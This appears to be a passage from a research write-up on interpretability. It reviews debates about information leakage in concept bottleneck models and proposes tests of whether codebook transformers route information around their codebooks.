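A side channel can also hold out-of-date information after someone corrects a concept. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Res-SCBM, a model that learns how the concepts and the side channel vary together, so correcting a concept also shifts the related side-channel variables. On animal photographs with only 9 of the original 85 concepts, Res-SCBM was right 91.77 percent of the time, compared with 68.20 percent for a hard model without a side channel.

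The side channel in that comparison had only 20 binary variables. A fully discrete channel can therefore carry a lot of useful unlabelled information, which is also the problem with unexplained codes.

Marcou and colleagues then enlarged the side channel to 500 variables in a bird-identification task. Correcting the concepts made almost no difference to accuracy, so the label predictor was apparently relying on the side channel. Corrections improved accuracy again when training also rewarded correct predictions made with every concept set to its true value. This shows that the label predictor was using the concepts, but the side channel could still have contained a copy of them.

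### Is leakage harmful?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage undermines the purpose of these models. Ordinary training requires each variable to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, one variable could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement. Changing that variable to correct a concept would then change other information too.

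In one experiment, models had to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about it. A standard concept bottleneck model was right 99.9 percent of the time, which shows how much information can leak. Two models that round their concepts were right only 24.2 percent of the time.

Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each variable toward a fixed value, such as 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the standard model, the variables removed 28.1 percent of the uncertainty about a property the concepts left out. The strongest penalty reduced this to zero, and accuracy fell to 24.9 percent. The researchers consider this drop appropriate because the concepts didn't contain the answer. On ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles, the penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5 to 17.6 percent.

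Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. In this view, leakage is benign if it supplies the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in a part of the model that people can change. A model can then use the extra information and still respond properly to corrections.

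Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird classifier with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled variables, and rewarded it for classifying correctly when every concept was set to its true value. It reached 73.31 percent accuracy, compared with 47.61 percent for a model designed to avoid leakage, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. The two models also relied on similar concepts. Of the five variables with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.31 were the same in both models, compared with 2.01 when the classifier was trained without that reward.

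These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections ineffective. They are weaker evidence that the leaky model is equally interpretable, because its 500 unlabelled variables could together have a large effect even if each has a small weight. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a model with an incomplete concept list can only partly explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. But the model without leakage at least limits what the unexplained part can contribute.

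The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, putting the missing information in a separate variable so that the labelled variables stay free of it. Whether controlled leakage is acceptable depends on what people need from the model. A doctor who wants to correct a mistaken concept may be better off with the more accurate leaky model. An auditor who needs to know everything that influenced a prediction can't rely on a leaky model's concepts alone.

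### Proposed tests for codebook transformers

Researchers could adapt four tests from this work to codebook transformers, but the tests' value depends on where the codebooks are. If every attention head has a codebook, context can't bypass the codes, so the results of some tests are known in advance, and running them mainly checks the software or the method. Researchers would learn more from running those tests on a model with codebooks only on its MLPs.

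One test would compare texts that end in the same token and select the same codes at that token. If "le train" and "the train" activate the same MLP codes but lead to different predictions, information about the language must have bypassed the codebooks. If many such pairs lead to the same predictions, the bypass has little effect on those texts. But in a model with 1,024 active codes per layer, exact matches may occur only between nearly identical texts, whose predictions would be similar anyway. Matching only some of the codes would produce more varied pairs, but the unmatched codes could then explain any difference in predictions. The number task with k = 1 would be an easier place to start.

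Researchers could also create the match themselves by holding the codes fixed while everything else changes, as suggested earlier. They could run this test in both directions between two texts, much as Zabounidis and colleagues swapped both concepts and side channels. If the prediction follows the codes both times, they carry most of the information that determines it, whereas if it follows the rest of the network, most of that information travels through the bypass.

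The model was never trained on such mixtures, so it may respond to the conflict in a way it never would to real text. Swapping between similar texts would reduce this problem.

A third test would check whether the residual stream contains information that can't be predicted from the codes. Researchers would train one probe to identify a property, such as the language of the text, from the codes alone, and another from the codes and the stream together. If the second probe did better, the stream would seem to contain information about that property that the codes lack. If both did equally well, either the stream adds nothing or the probes can't detect what it adds.

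A weak probe can also create a false gap by failing to use information in combinations of codes. Researchers can check for this in a model with codebooks on every head. If the first probe receives all the head codes so far, the current token and its position, the stream can't add any information, so any gap must come from the probes.

Even a real gap wouldn't show that the model uses the information. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot task, a probe on the CEM's internal vectors detected whether unfamiliar feet were pointy with 99 percent accuracy, but the label predictor made little use of this information. The probe's accuracy fell to between 30 and 90 percent when it was trained only on familiar feet.

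The test requiring the most compute would be to retrain the model with shuffled codes. At every training step, each codebook would output the codes selected for a random token from another text, so its output would carry no information about the current text. The shuffling has to be random each time because later layers could learn to reverse a fixed rearrangement. If the retrained model predicted text almost as well as one trained with normal codes, the other paths could supply nearly all the information needed for prediction. If it did much worse, the codes would seem to carry information that the other paths can't easily replace.

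The retraining and shuffling results could both be misleading. A retrained model may learn to use a bypass that the original ignored, which would make the original's codes look less important than they are. Shuffling the codes adds noise to the residual stream, which could lower accuracy even if the codes carried nothing useful. Training another model whose codebooks always output the same codes would help separate these effects, because constant codes remove the information without adding noise.
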